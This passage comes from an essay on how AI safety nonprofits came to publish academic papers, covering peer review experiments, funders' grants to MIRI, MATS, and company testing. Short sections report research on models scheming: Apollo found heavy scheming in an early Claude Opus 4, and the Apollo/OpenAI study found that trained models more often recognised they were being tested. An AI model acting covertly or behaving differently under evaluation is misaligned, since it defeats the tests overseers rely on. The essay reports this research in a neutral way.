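| Main claim | Grokking is closely related to phase changes, sudden jumps in ability during training | Measures based on the algorithm improve smoothly before the sudden jump |
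| Checks on other networks | Several, but not exhaustive | Four more runs of the same network, plus other depths, amounts of data, moduli and training penalties |
| Speculation about causes | In the main text, labelled as speculative | In an appendix |
| Earlier research | Discussed where relevant | Also has its own section |
| Extras | Ideas for follow-up projects and an offer to hire an assistant | Statements on reproducibility and each author's contribution |

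The additional checks made it clearer when the result holds. With a modulus of 53, the network never learned to generalize under the original settings and needed a stronger penalty on large weights. With 401, it generalized immediately, without grokking. But whenever a network the team trained with this kind of penalty learned to generalize, it used some version of the same algorithm. The forum post gave readers much less evidence for these findings.

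Nanda later added a review to *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, describing the ICLR submission as his first serious experience with peer review. He thought it had made the writing, ideas and experiments much better, but regretted that some of the more interesting speculation had ended up in an appendix. He also found academic conventions tedious and was grateful to his co-author Lawrence Chan for doing almost all the work of following them.

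It's hard to say how much the reviewers contributed. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Chan tested whether the findings applied to other networks and created an additional measure, while Jacob Steinhardt, who like Chan was at Berkeley, suggested presenting the work in terms of progress measures. The prospect of review may have motivated these changes, but two skilled co-authors could have improved the work without it.

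Reviewers also didn't catch every error. An appendix in the arXiv version correctly describes a stronger weight penalty as making grokking faster, but the same sentence reverses the figures, giving about 3,000 rounds of training for the weakest penalty and 20,000 for the strongest. The mistake doesn't affect the main result, but it shows that acceptance guarantees little about the details in an appendix.

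Nanda credited conference publication with some of the work's success in attracting people to the field, though probably less than half. He thought the work's popularity on Twitter was much more important for making people aware of it, but that publication made it easier to cite and more respectable.

### Would a second committee have accepted it?

Acceptance would be a strong signal of quality if different reviewers reliably picked the same papers. NeurIPS has tested this twice. In 2014 its organizers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, split the reviewers into two committees and had both independently decide whether to accept about 10% of the submissions. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers, or 26%.

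Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, again about a tenth of the submissions (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, 2023). This time the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers. Decisions had not become noticeably less consistent, even though the conference had grown several times larger.

Disagreement on a quarter of all papers understates how much committees differ over which ones to accept, because most submissions get rejected and committees agree easily on many of those. Suppose, with numbers rounded to match the experiments, that two committees judge the same 80 papers and each accepts 20. They both accept 10, both reject 50, and disagree about the other 20. Each committee therefore rejects half of the papers that the other accepts.

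The decisions were still far from random. If both committees had chosen at random, they would have agreed to accept only five papers. In the example, an accepted paper has a 50% chance with the second committee, compared with about 17% for a rejected one. Acceptance is evidence that other reviewers would like the paper, but a single rejection is fairly weak evidence about a particular result. Authors with a decent paper therefore have good reason to resubmit, which delays publication and gives the next conference more papers to review.

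Consistent decisions can also be inaccurate, because two committees can share a blind spot. Cortes and Lawrence's *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) followed the 2014 papers for seven years. Reviewers' quality scores correlated with later citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, but not among accepted papers. The paper concluded that the process had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, particularly for safety work with a small audience, but this result fits the pattern of disagreement between the committees.

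Both experiments took place before reviewers could easily have a language model write their reviews. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, analysed about 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 and classified 21% as fully AI-generated. Such software makes mistakes, and the company benefits from alarming results. Even so, an author who spends 100 hours on a paper partly to get expert criticism may now receive some reviews written by a language model instead.

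There is also some evidence that reviewers miss simple faults. In January 2026, GPTZero, another detection company, reported finding about 100 invented citations in roughly 50 of the 4,841 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers it had scanned. Each of these papers had several reviewers, and apparently none of them checked the invented citations or considered them a reason to reject the paper. However, these were only about 1% of the papers scanned, and a false reference doesn't make an experiment wrong. Nobody has published a repeat of the two-committee experiment under present conditions, so it is unclear whether decisions have become less consistent.

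### Does peer review find the truth?

Michael Cohen, who studied AI safety as a doctoral student at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called peer review at prestigious venues the best institution ever invented for finding the truth together. His main argument was that many communities have wanted such an institution, and almost every academic discipline has settled on peer review. He concluded that a small community of clever people should not expect to design a better one from first principles.

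Cohen did not think forum comments could replace peer review. Commenters may lack expertise, and they can't stop publication, so authors have less reason to take their objections seriously. If an argument is still unresolved after six replies, the post stays up and hardly anyone reads the exchange. He also worried that a claim could become accepted because many people in the community had called it worth looking into. His example was the claim that an advanced AI system trained to imitate people would probably kill everyone, which he considered false and had never seen defended in a peer-reviewed paper.

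Cohen responded to the complaint that review is slow and expensive by saying that checking claims takes effort under any system. He also rejected the excuse that outside reviewers can't understand arguments about AI and extinction, because his own argument that advanced AI could cause it had passed peer review.

His argument from the spread of peer review is weakened by its assumption that institutions spread because they work, which Meyer and Rowan and DiMaggio and Powell questioned. Universities and governments could have adopted peer review because it made their decisions look legitimate. Cohen's partial answer was that people would not keep giving status to reviewed work unless reviewers could at least partly separate good research from bad. The NeurIPS experiments support this modest claim, but they don't justify treating acceptance as proof of quality.

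Critics often describe peer review as a way of guarding status. One alignment researcher with a few physics publications had received only one useful comment from reviewers, about a typo in an equation, and regarded the rest as gatekeeping. This is one person's experience in another field, and Nanda's experience was better. But it fits the idea that reviewers put more effort into deciding whether a paper belongs in the venue than into improving it.

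A paper can also be correct without being very relevant. Cohen had published a theorem at a leading AI theory conference describing, in his summary, an agent that would reach at least human-level intelligence without aiming to kill everyone. He was disappointed that the forum post about it received only 22 upvotes and one comment. A reader who admired his work replied that the theorem depended on assumptions that made it much less relevant to real systems, and that academics often choose assumptions because they make a problem easier to solve. Cohen disputed part of this. Another reader pointed out that papers at least state their assumptions, whereas most other work relies on equally strong ones without mentioning them.

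This exchange suggests that conferences and forums are good at checking different things. A theory reviewer can check whether a proof follows from its assumptions, but may have no opinion on whether those assumptions describe a future AI system. Forum readers care a lot about that question, but few of them will work through the proof. A safety result needs both checks, which is a reason to publish in both places if the authors have the time.

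The researcher who had complained about physics reviewers later became more sympathetic to peer review. They thought that being asked to review a particular piece of work could motivate them to put in more effort than they would for a public post. A nonprofit can get that benefit without a conference, for instance by paying an expert to review a draft, but a private review doesn't come with a venue name that outsiders recognize.

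## Did funders and AI companies ask for citable work?

Funders rarely told AI safety nonprofits in writing to produce papers. They asked for work they could judge, and a paper was one way to provide it. The largest funder increased its support for MIRI after MIRI had stopped publishing most of its research, which pressure from funders to publish can't explain. AI companies mostly needed test results in time for a product release, and a web report was enough.

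### A proposal to pay only for legible work

The clearest call for coercive pressure came from David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. In a 2023 forum post, he gave a stylized account of a few conversations with safety researchers outside universities. He had urged them to write up their work properly and submit it to machine learning venues. They replied that this was a lot of effort, and that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Krueger thought they were missing strangers with useful expertise, especially now that machine learning researchers were getting interested in safety. They agreed, but said they didn't know how to write such papers and had no time or desire to learn. He concluded that they had an incentive problem, and that their funding should be "conditional on you producing legible outputs".

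Krueger, who worked at a university, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics had written off alignment as "very fringe". One reader of his post had shown forum articles to people in machine learning. Some of them couldn't say whether the claims were wrong, because the claims weren't tied to code or mathematics.

Krueger also had the more cynical thought that not publishing protects a group's position in its field. Anyone who wants to work on the topic has to talk to the group, and no better-qualified competitor can make its work obsolete. He added that he wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives, and that incentives can matter even when nobody acts on them consciously.

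Several readers found the moat argument implausible. Anyone can read a forum post for free, so its author controls very little. If anything, an author who only posts has less protection, because academics give credit for papers and may take an idea from a forum without citing it. One critic thought it more likely that researchers find academic writing tedious and talk themselves into thinking it isn't worth the effort. That seems right for groups that post openly, but the moat argument is stronger against groups that keep their results internal.

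Some readers also objected to the idea of conditional funding. One pointed out that a funder can get people to do almost anything by paying only for that, so the funder should be sure that papers are worth more than the work they displace. Thousands of academics already work under this condition, and adding a dozen safety researchers might achieve little. Another reader, who had worked full time on alignment for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper about it, thought that aiming for machine learning conferences would halve some researchers' useful output, and do worse damage if it changed what they chose to study.

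A supporter of Krueger answered that this was the wrong calculation because publication is a public good. The author does the work and other people get most of the benefit, so researchers who consider only how publishing affects themselves will publish too little. This is a fair argument for some kind of subsidy, but it doesn't show that conferences should be subsidized. The same supporter thought that an arXiv preprint brings many of the benefits without the work of review.

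Krueger's post also suggests that funders were not yet enforcing this condition throughout the field in 2023, since he would hardly have proposed it if they were. By then FAR.AI had been releasing papers for more than six months. Some researchers did feel pressure from funders. One forum commenter complained about the "legibility loops" that people must obey to get money, and thought that having to show progress so often slowed down the most capable researchers. But showing progress to a funder is a different task from publishing a conference paper.

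### How Open Philanthropy judged MIRI's research

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its unusually frank 2016 account of a grant to MIRI is the best record of what a funder wanted from a group whose work was hard to judge.

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its best recent results and received five. One had appeared in the proceedings of a theorem-proving conference, two were arXiv preprints, and one was an unpublished draft. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth, so it presented that result in person and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. If Open Philanthropy had wanted only published papers, it could have refused to consider the last two.

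Four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, reviewed the four written results. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. The staff and advisers then spent a day comparing impressions.

The reviewers mostly found MIRI's work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy summarized its advisers' view by saying that everything they had reviewed, taken together, was comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. It gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

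The exception was the conference paper, which was about software that checks proofs about its own reasoning. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. This is consistent with conference acceptance being a sign of quality, but the evidence is only one paper and one outside reviewer, whom Open Philanthropy had trouble finding.

MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. Open Philanthropy reported this prediction and admitted that it saw no compelling alternative to the reviews. The prediction may have been correct, but it is of little use to a funder, because a group with bad research could make the same prediction.

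Much of the criticism was about MIRI's choice of research problems. The advisers generally didn't think that solving them would be crucial for reducing the risk, and thought this was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy also worried that MIRI had little contact with mainstream academia and very little hands-on experience with machine learning. Its intuition was that safety research works best when it stays close to current machine learning.

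A nonprofit that took this seriously would hire people from machine learning, run experiments, and probably end up writing papers. But Open Philanthropy didn't ask for papers. It expected to reassess MIRI after two years and said it would then probably need a stronger and "easier-to-evaluate" case for the existing research, impressive results from a newer machine learning agenda, or some other kind of impact. MIRI had announced that agenda in May 2016, before Open Philanthropy decided on the grant, although the two organizations had been talking for years.

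If papers could have secured the larger grant, writing them would have been worth the time. Converting five pieces of work into papers at 150 hours each takes 750 hours, less than half of one researcher's working year. But MIRI already had preprints and a conference paper, and had begun presenting papers at UAI, a conference on uncertainty in AI. One forum reader found this heartening and thought the comparison to a graduate student was too harsh. The funder still did its own review of work that a conference had accepted.

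That review also shows why papers appeal to funders who don't ask for any particular kind of work. Open Philanthropy used a dozen reviewers and weeks of staff time to decide on one grant, and one of its reasons for making the grant was the time MIRI had put into the process. It could not do this for every applicant. When a paper is submitted to a conference, unpaid reviewers do some of the checking, though the quality varies.

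### One good review in 2017

A year later, in October 2017, the funder reconsidered the amount and gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The main reason, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), was a very positive review of logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. MIRI had presented this result only in person the year before.

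The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety. At least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers and the machine learning community in general considered this person outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone as qualified who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Most of its advisers remained sceptical, but the funder now saw a stronger case that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

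Academic standing clearly mattered here, but it was the reader's standing, and the reader's endorsement served as one of Meyer and Rowan's external criteria of worth. A nonprofit could conclude from this that it should impress a few respected researchers, which it could do with a preprint, a talk or a long conversation.

Open Philanthropy gave a second reason, unrelated to research. In 2016 it had made few grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI might have looked like a strong endorsement. By 2017 it had made several more grants and worried less about this. It knew other donors would treat the size of its grants as a sign of quality, much as they might treat a conference acceptance.

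### Larger grants after MIRI stopped publishing

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new results internal, because some of them might speed up the development of dangerous AI. If funders had been coercing nonprofits into publishing, MIRI would probably have lost funding, but its grants from Open Philanthropy grew.

| Grant to MIRI | Total | Average per year | MIRI's publishing at the time | Main stated basis for the amount |
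|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | $0.5 million | Mostly open | Past contributions and possible value, despite weak reviews |
| October 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | $1.25 million | Mostly open | One excellent review, and less worry about endorsement |
| February 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | $1.33 million, on top of the 2017 grant | Internal by default | A committee's combined judgments |
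| 2020 | $7.70 million over two years | $3.85 million | Internal by default | A committee's combined judgments |

The last two grants come to about $10.4 million. The 2019 figure includes money the funder added that November, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019). MIRI (2020) called the 2020 grant its largest to date. Together with the second half of the 2019 grant, it provided $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of MIRI's expected spending in 2020 and 2021.

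MIRI got most of its money from one funder, and it moved away from publishing as that dependence increased. Coercive pressure should work best on an organization in that position, so this is strong evidence against a general demand for papers.

This evidence is limited because the committee that set the later grants may simply have had different standards from the technical staff. Daniel Dewey's technical review had shaped the 2016 grant, but the Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the amount of both later grants by combining its members' judgments. Nothing suggests that Dewey or the advisers had come to like the research much more. In a separate write-up, Dewey put the chance that MIRI's main line of theory would be very helpful at around 10%. Open Philanthropy wrote in its account of the 2020 grant that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before.

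MIRI also had a history that a new nonprofit lacks. Open Philanthropy credited it with describing the problem of giving AI the right values as early as 2001, when few others paid attention, and with inspiring other researchers. Open Philanthropy had also read MIRI's open work closely for years before the secrecy began. A group founded in 2022 could not have expected $7.7 million from the same funder while keeping its results confidential. It needed work it could show, which in machine learning usually means a paper.

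Other donors cared even less about papers. In early 2020, MIRI also received $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, instead of the $600,000 it had expected, and $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. By the end of 2021, after some large cryptocurrency donations, it had about $30 million in cash and pledges, enough for about five years of planned spending.

### A donor who stopped giving

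One donor, who writes as Larks, withdrew support because of secrecy. From 2016 to 2021, Larks published a long annual comparison of AI safety organizations for other potential donors. Larks tried to read what each organization had produced that year and compared it with the organization's budget, roughly as a securities analyst would assess a company.

The comparisons focused on papers and gave little weight to public outreach, partly because papers are much easier to measure. Larks also thought that progress depended on persuading AI researchers, and that good technical work would persuade them better than popular writing or politics.

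Larks found MIRI's new policy very awkward. If donors refuse to fund secret research, they push researchers to reveal dangerous findings to get money. But if donors pay anyone who claims to be doing important secret work, charlatans can take advantage of them. A group might also stay silent because it has failed to produce anything, or because it enjoys believing it has exciting secrets. Larks suggested that major donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to smaller ones, but saw no sign that MIRI had arranged this.

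Larks wrote the conclusion of the 2018 comparison in a simple cipher so that readers could make up their own minds first. In it, Larks said that after many years of giving to MIRI, they could not do so in good faith that year, mainly because of its lack of disclosure but also because of its large budget and reserves. Larks gave instead to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, having been impressed by the volume and quality of its research, and to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small group that studies several kinds of disaster.

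This is a documented case of a nonprofit losing money because it didn't publish. But Larks wanted disclosure in any form, so MIRI could have kept this donor with a few substantial posts. In the 2018 comparison, Larks counted a sequence of MIRI blog posts as research and found it very intuitive, and in the 2021 one, Larks reviewed forum posts alongside conference papers. Larks also thought peer review was extremely bad at keeping out weak safety papers, many of which amounted to telling an AI to learn ethics from data.

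One researcher whose work MIRI funded thought Larks had gone too far. The researcher argued that donors can judge an organization by its public work without requiring that all its work be public, just as they shouldn't reject a charity for having overheads. On this view, donors should treat secret work as overhead and ask whether the public work justifies the whole budget. MIRI would still have done badly on that test in 2018, because Larks found that it had published almost nothing.

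Larks also suggested that a new group should get its money from people who know it well. In this view, once the group has more easily verifiable signs of quality, it can draw on larger pools of money from less expert donors. This would make papers more valuable to a growing nonprofit than to one with a single well-informed patron, which may explain why MIRI could manage without publishing papers.

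It's unclear how much these comparisons influenced donations. *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019* (2019), a post on the popular blog Slate Star Codex, recommended Larks's comparison to readers who wanted to donate to AI safety. But Larks was never sure how many people the project had helped. Even if the comparisons rewarded publishing, they may not have moved enough money to change what any nonprofit did.

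### Selecting applicants who have papers

A funder can encourage papers without asking for them by favoring applicants who have published some. Suppose 200 groups apply for grants and half of them have published papers. If the funder accepts 20 of the groups with papers and five of the others, 80% of the grantees will have published papers. Groups that plan to apply next year can see this and may conclude that publishing would improve their chances.

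The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with powerful technologies, ran one of the first large grant programmes for AI safety. In the *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017), the institute's president reported that it had given $7.1 million to 37 teams, which had "already published scores of scientific papers". The institute evidently regarded papers as proof that the money had been well spent. Papers may not have been a condition of the grants, but applicants could guess that the institute hoped for them.

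Open Philanthropy selected for academic ability more directly when it funded individuals. In 2020 it paid about $2.3 million over five years to support 10 doctoral students in machine learning, chosen from more than 380 applicants. Open Philanthropy (2020) listed academic excellence first among its criteria, followed by technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in the long-term effects of AI. These students would have written papers for their doctorates anyway, so the money didn't change their publishing habits, but it did increase the number of safety researchers who had those habits.

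Funders can also influence the form of research by choosing its subject in calls for proposals. In late 2023, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks that measure how well AI agents handle realistic tasks, and in 2025 it planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research. A nonprofit that accepts money for a benchmark agrees to build a standard machine learning product, whether or not it also writes a paper. But these calls came too late to have started the shift, because FAR.AI and METR were already publishing.

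A more recent programme was selective without explicitly requiring papers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, set up the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund alignment research. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at most 7.5% of the applications.

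UK AISI assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team. Shortlisted applicants worked with its staff to improve their plans and budgets, and expert reviewers and a moderation board then judged the full proposals. Publications were not among the criteria, but a reviewer assessing several hundred unfamiliar teams will probably look at what they have published, because it is the quickest available evidence of capability.

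The three projects that UK AISI chose to highlight fit this suspicion. Professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford lead two of them, and LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, runs the third. But such examples are partly publicity, and applicants with famous names may also have had the best ideas. A fair test would compare the success rates of applicants with equally good proposals but different publication records, which would require information about the 740 or more who received no funding.

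Applicants don't always need papers to answer a sceptical donor. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025), one reader pointed out that other organizations had to explain to effectiveness-minded funders why they deserved money, and hoped MIRI could give concrete answers too. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, defended the record of its theoretical research by saying that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of AI agency. A donor could check that claim of influence by asking researchers or reading what they write.

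### What AI companies needed

Unlike most funders, AI companies can give nonprofits access to a model before its release. A company that wants outsiders to test a model chooses the testers and decides how long they have. This gives it considerable power over METR and Apollo Research, whose work depends on such access.

Companies publish some of the results in system cards, which accompany new models and describe their abilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 described tests by both METR and Apollo. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 reported that Apollo had found so much scheming in an early version that it advised against releasing it. In both cases the company needed a summary of the findings by launch day. METR published its longer account of GPT-5 on its own website.

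Conference review would have come too late for either release. Anonymous reviewers also couldn't have repeated the tests, because they had no access to the unreleased versions. Their criticism of the methods might still have helped with the next round of testing.

Companies may still care about papers when they choose outside testers. A tester lends a system card credibility only if readers think the tester is competent, and earlier papers help to establish that. Apollo's published work on scheming could do this, for example. This is again selection. A well-made report or benchmark on a website might work just as well.

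In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI released a joint paper as a preprint. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to consult written rules against covert behavior before acting. In tests that differed from the training, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. A few serious failures remained, and the trained models recognized more often that they were being tested, which explained part of the improvement.

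A full paper made sense here because other companies might use the training method. Readers needed to see the models compared before and after training, with enough detail to judge whether the models had improved or had only detected the tests. A one-page summary in a system card would have left most of this out. Apollo and OpenAI could publish all of it in a preprint without waiting for a conference to accept the work.

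Companies may not have cared much about conferences even for their own safety research. In a discussion of how to evaluate alignment work from 2018, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said that OpenAI and DeepMind didn't try very hard to get their papers into top conferences. This was one outsider's impression, and both companies have published plenty of conference papers on other subjects. But a company that releases its own safety results as preprints has little reason to insist on conference papers from a nonprofit.

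Companies also pay for safety research through other funders. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million available to the Alignment Project, whose other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. UK AISI and its reviewers choose the projects, so some of the companies' money reaches researchers through a process much like academic grant review. A list of papers is likely to help an applicant in that process, even if no company asked for one.

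## Did trained researchers bring the norms with them, or did nonprofits imitate academic prestige?

Both happened, but in different groups. In 2011 and 2012 MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, turned to academic publishing partly to look credible, at the urging of someone who had never published in a philosophy journal. A decade later, the leaders of several new nonprofits had written machine learning papers for their doctorates and kept writing them.

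A nonprofit that imitates a university laboratory and one that employs the laboratory's former students will both upload LaTeX preprints and submit to NeurIPS, so they look much the same from outside. Telling them apart requires knowing who wanted the papers and why.

### Who the nonprofits hire

If trained researchers brought the norms with them, the groups with the most staff trained in machine learning should publish the most papers. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety both have doctorates from Berkeley, where they did machine learning research. FAR.AI released papers in its first year, and the Center for AI Safety describes conference publication as a normal part of its work.

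Redwood Research had a different staff and published less. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, an anonymous 2023 forum post, reported that Redwood hired almost exclusively from the effective altruism community and had few senior machine learning researchers. The most experienced had spent four years at OpenAI. The chief technology officer had been a software engineer and then a researcher at MIRI, and the chief executive had a physics doctorate and a few machine learning papers. An employee with a machine learning doctorate had recently left.

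Redwood had received about $21 million and had employed up to 15 researchers at a time, but conferences had accepted only two of its papers, one at NeurIPS in 2022 and one at ICLR in 2023. Many of its other results appeared only on the Alignment Forum, which machine learning researchers outside the safety community rarely read or cite. According to the critics, Redwood had never written up a significant part of its research.

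The critics, who included two technical safety researchers, had shown Redwood a draft and made corrections. They thought Redwood held back from publishing mainly because of the time it would take, since Redwood did much of its research only to decide what to work on next. They had also heard that some of Redwood's leaders worried about adding weak papers to the literature. Redwood could also hope to influence researchers from AI companies in person, because its staff met them at a shared office it ran.

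The critics didn't find these reasons convincing. In their experience, writing up takes 10–20% of a project's time, and a write-up is useful even internally, for instance when a new person joins. The highest estimate for turning a post into a paper, 150 hours, fits this range if the project took 750 to 1,500 hours. That is plausible for a long series of experiments, but not for a conceptual post written in 20 hours. The critics also doubted that personal contacts could replace papers, because even senior staff can't always steer their own company. Several senior staff at OpenAI had disagreed with its decisions and left to found Anthropic.

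The critics' best example of what Redwood lost was a project to train a language model never to describe someone being injured. Redwood admitted that the project fell well short of this goal, and it still found failures in random samples of the model's output. This did not surprise the critics, because hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to make models resist hostile inputs. On RobustBench, a benchmark for this problem, the best model still classified fewer than half of the test images correctly after an attacker had changed them almost imperceptibly. A more thorough literature review might have saved Redwood considerable time and money, whether or not it published anything.

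One reader disputed the critics' claim that four years at OpenAI gave someone about as much experience as a new doctorate. If the reader was right, Redwood had more machine learning experience than the critics allowed and still sent little to conferences, which would weaken the case for professionalization. But OpenAI reportedly didn't try very hard to get its safety papers into top conferences, so someone trained there may bring a habit of running experiments without the habit of submitting papers.

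Redwood's funding could explain its record equally well. Open Philanthropy had provided about $20 million of the $21 million, one of its leaders sat on Redwood's board, and many of its staff worked in an office Redwood ran. The critics pointed out that such a funder already knew Redwood's plans and didn't need papers to judge them. Redwood therefore had little outside pressure to publish and few people in the habit of publishing, so we can't tell from its case which mattered more.

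### Learning to publish without a doctorate

Many people now learn these norms outside universities. MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. The mentors come from AI companies and from nonprofits such as Redwood, METR and Apollo Research, which MATS alumni co-founded. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports a survey in which only 20% of respondents had a doctorate, 40% had at most a master's degree and 40% had at most a bachelor's, so most of them would have picked up the norms without completing a doctorate.

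Most of them do publish. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026) counts alumni's publications and citations, assigning each person to their last cohort. MATS divides most cohorts into two parts, which the table combines.

| MATS cohort | Alumni counted | With at least one publication | Mean citations per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51 | 33 (65%) | 44 |
| 6 | 75 | 57 (76%) | 35 |
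| 7 | 73 | 56 (77%) | 16 |
| 8 | 96 | 57 (59%) | 7 |
| 9 | 87 | 12 (14%) | 2 |

Fellows in cohort 9 had only had about six months to publish, compared with about two years for cohort 6, so their low figures don't mean that MATS has lost interest in papers. Across cohorts 5 to 8, 69% of alumni had published something.

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS analysed survey answers from 106 alumni. About 64% reported a publication since the fellowship, and about a third reported a paper at a top conference, which is roughly half of those who had published. These shares are probably too high for alumni as a whole, because successful people are more likely to answer such a survey.

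It's hard to say how much of this the fellowship caused. MATS tried to predict from application data which fellows would later publish. Given one fellow who did and one who didn't, its model ranked the first higher about three times out of four. MATS built and tested the model on the same small groups, so its real accuracy is probably lower. For the two most recent cohorts in the analysis, the best single predictor was a score for the applicant's existing publication record. Many fellows may therefore have been in the habit of publishing before they arrived.

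MATS also selects for machine learning skills. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and about 120 received offers. On the empirical research track, machine learning engineering made up 17.5% of an applicant's score and mathematics 7%. A nonprofit that recruits from MATS alumni will hire many people who run experiments well, even if it never asks whether they have published.

When asked how MATS had helped, 32 alumni named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS concluded that connections and credentials mattered more than skills, although more alumni named skills than any other benefit. These answers hint at why papers matter to alumni. Writing a paper is practice in research, and an employee can show the paper to a future employer, which they usually can't do with an internal memo.

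### What mentors teach

Neel Nanda, who has supervised more than 20 papers, described how he teaches this in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025). He advises authors to reduce a project to one to three claims, find the experiments that best support each one, and then look for mistakes, assuming there is one. If a new method combines three changes, they should remove one at a time to see which matter. They should also put effort into making the competing methods work well, because people naturally work harder on their own.

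Most of this advice concerns parts of a paper that a casual reader would never notice, which suggests the aim isn't only to look academic. Nanda tells authors to ask whether their evidence should change a reader's mind, rather than whether it resembles a stereotypical rigorous paper. If reading some examples by hand is good evidence, he says, they should report that and explain why.

Nanda considers peer review very bad at finding the truth and prefers writing blog posts to papers. But he recognizes that one or two first-author papers at top conferences can help a young researcher's career a lot. He therefore tells the people he mentors to spend most of a project doing the best science they can, then package it for reviewers near the end. If the packaging makes the paper noticeably worse, they can undo it before uploading the paper to arXiv.

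Mentors teach researchers to publish because employers elsewhere reward it. This is still professionalization, though it doesn't require anyone to believe in peer review. A safety nonprofit that hires one of these researchers gets someone who wants to publish, and a rule against publishing would make the job less attractive to them.

### A camp that doesn't aim for conferences

AI Safety Camp is a part-time programme in which teams of newcomers work on a research project. In a forum exchange about the quality of the camp's research, one of its organizers wrote that the camp did not focus on getting participants to submit to highly selective journals or machine learning conferences, and that such venues don't necessarily select for research that helps prevent human extinction.

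A researcher who had found attending ICML and NeurIPS very helpful replied that conferences offer more than publication, since newcomers meet experienced researchers there and get a sense of the field. For topics the field already cares about, peer review is also a basic check that work is new, clearly written and above some minimum standard. The researcher thought interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, was becoming such a topic.

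They disagree partly about which subjects the camp should encourage. Both can be right, because conference reviewers can judge an interpretability result much better than an argument about human extinction.

The researcher also admitted to relying on prestige to avoid applying their own possibly biased judgment to subjects they didn't know well. The organizer thought it was unhealthy for insiders to dismiss unfamiliar work on such surface impressions. The worry is fair, but the researcher had neither the time nor the expertise to read the camp's output in many areas. Even inside the safety community, people use what Meyer and Rowan called external criteria of worth.

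The camp's choice also shows that newcomers don't arrive with a fixed idea of how to publish. Comparing what similar recruits published after joining MATS or the camp would show how much the programme itself matters. Nobody has made that comparison, and the two programmes' participants probably differ to begin with.

### Alignment gets its own conference track

University researchers have also given alignment a place in ordinary academic publishing. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs a large annual conference on all kinds of AI research, announced a special track on AI alignment for its January 2026 meeting in Singapore (AAAI, 2025). The track's chairs, two from MIT and one from Colorado State University, wanted the academic community to treat alignment as fundamental a research question as making AI systems more capable.

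Reviewers on the track judged papers on relevance to alignment, engagement with existing literature, novelty and the quality of the evaluation. To meet the literature criterion, authors had to place their paper within alignment research and discuss earlier approaches. The criteria left open whether a forum post counts as literature, which matters because researchers first worked out many of the field's ideas on forums.

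The resulting proceedings, published by AAAI (2026), contain more than 90 papers. Gleave co-wrote one on attacks against the safeguards around AI models. Others deal with oversight of AI systems, deception, and systems for reporting AI incidents. But the proceedings also include papers on how well models perceive colors, how well they write Chinese essays, and how realistic generated 3D shapes look. Acceptance on the track is evidence that a paper passed review at a recognized conference, but weaker evidence that it addresses the dangers that led people to found safety nonprofits.

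The track came too late to start the shift, but it will probably help maintain it. When academics define a subject, write criteria for it and choose its reviewers, they do the kind of professional work that DiMaggio and Powell thought makes organizations more alike. A student can now submit a paper on controlling superintelligent systems to a mainstream conference without having to disguise the topic.

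### Why the Singularity Institute wanted journal articles

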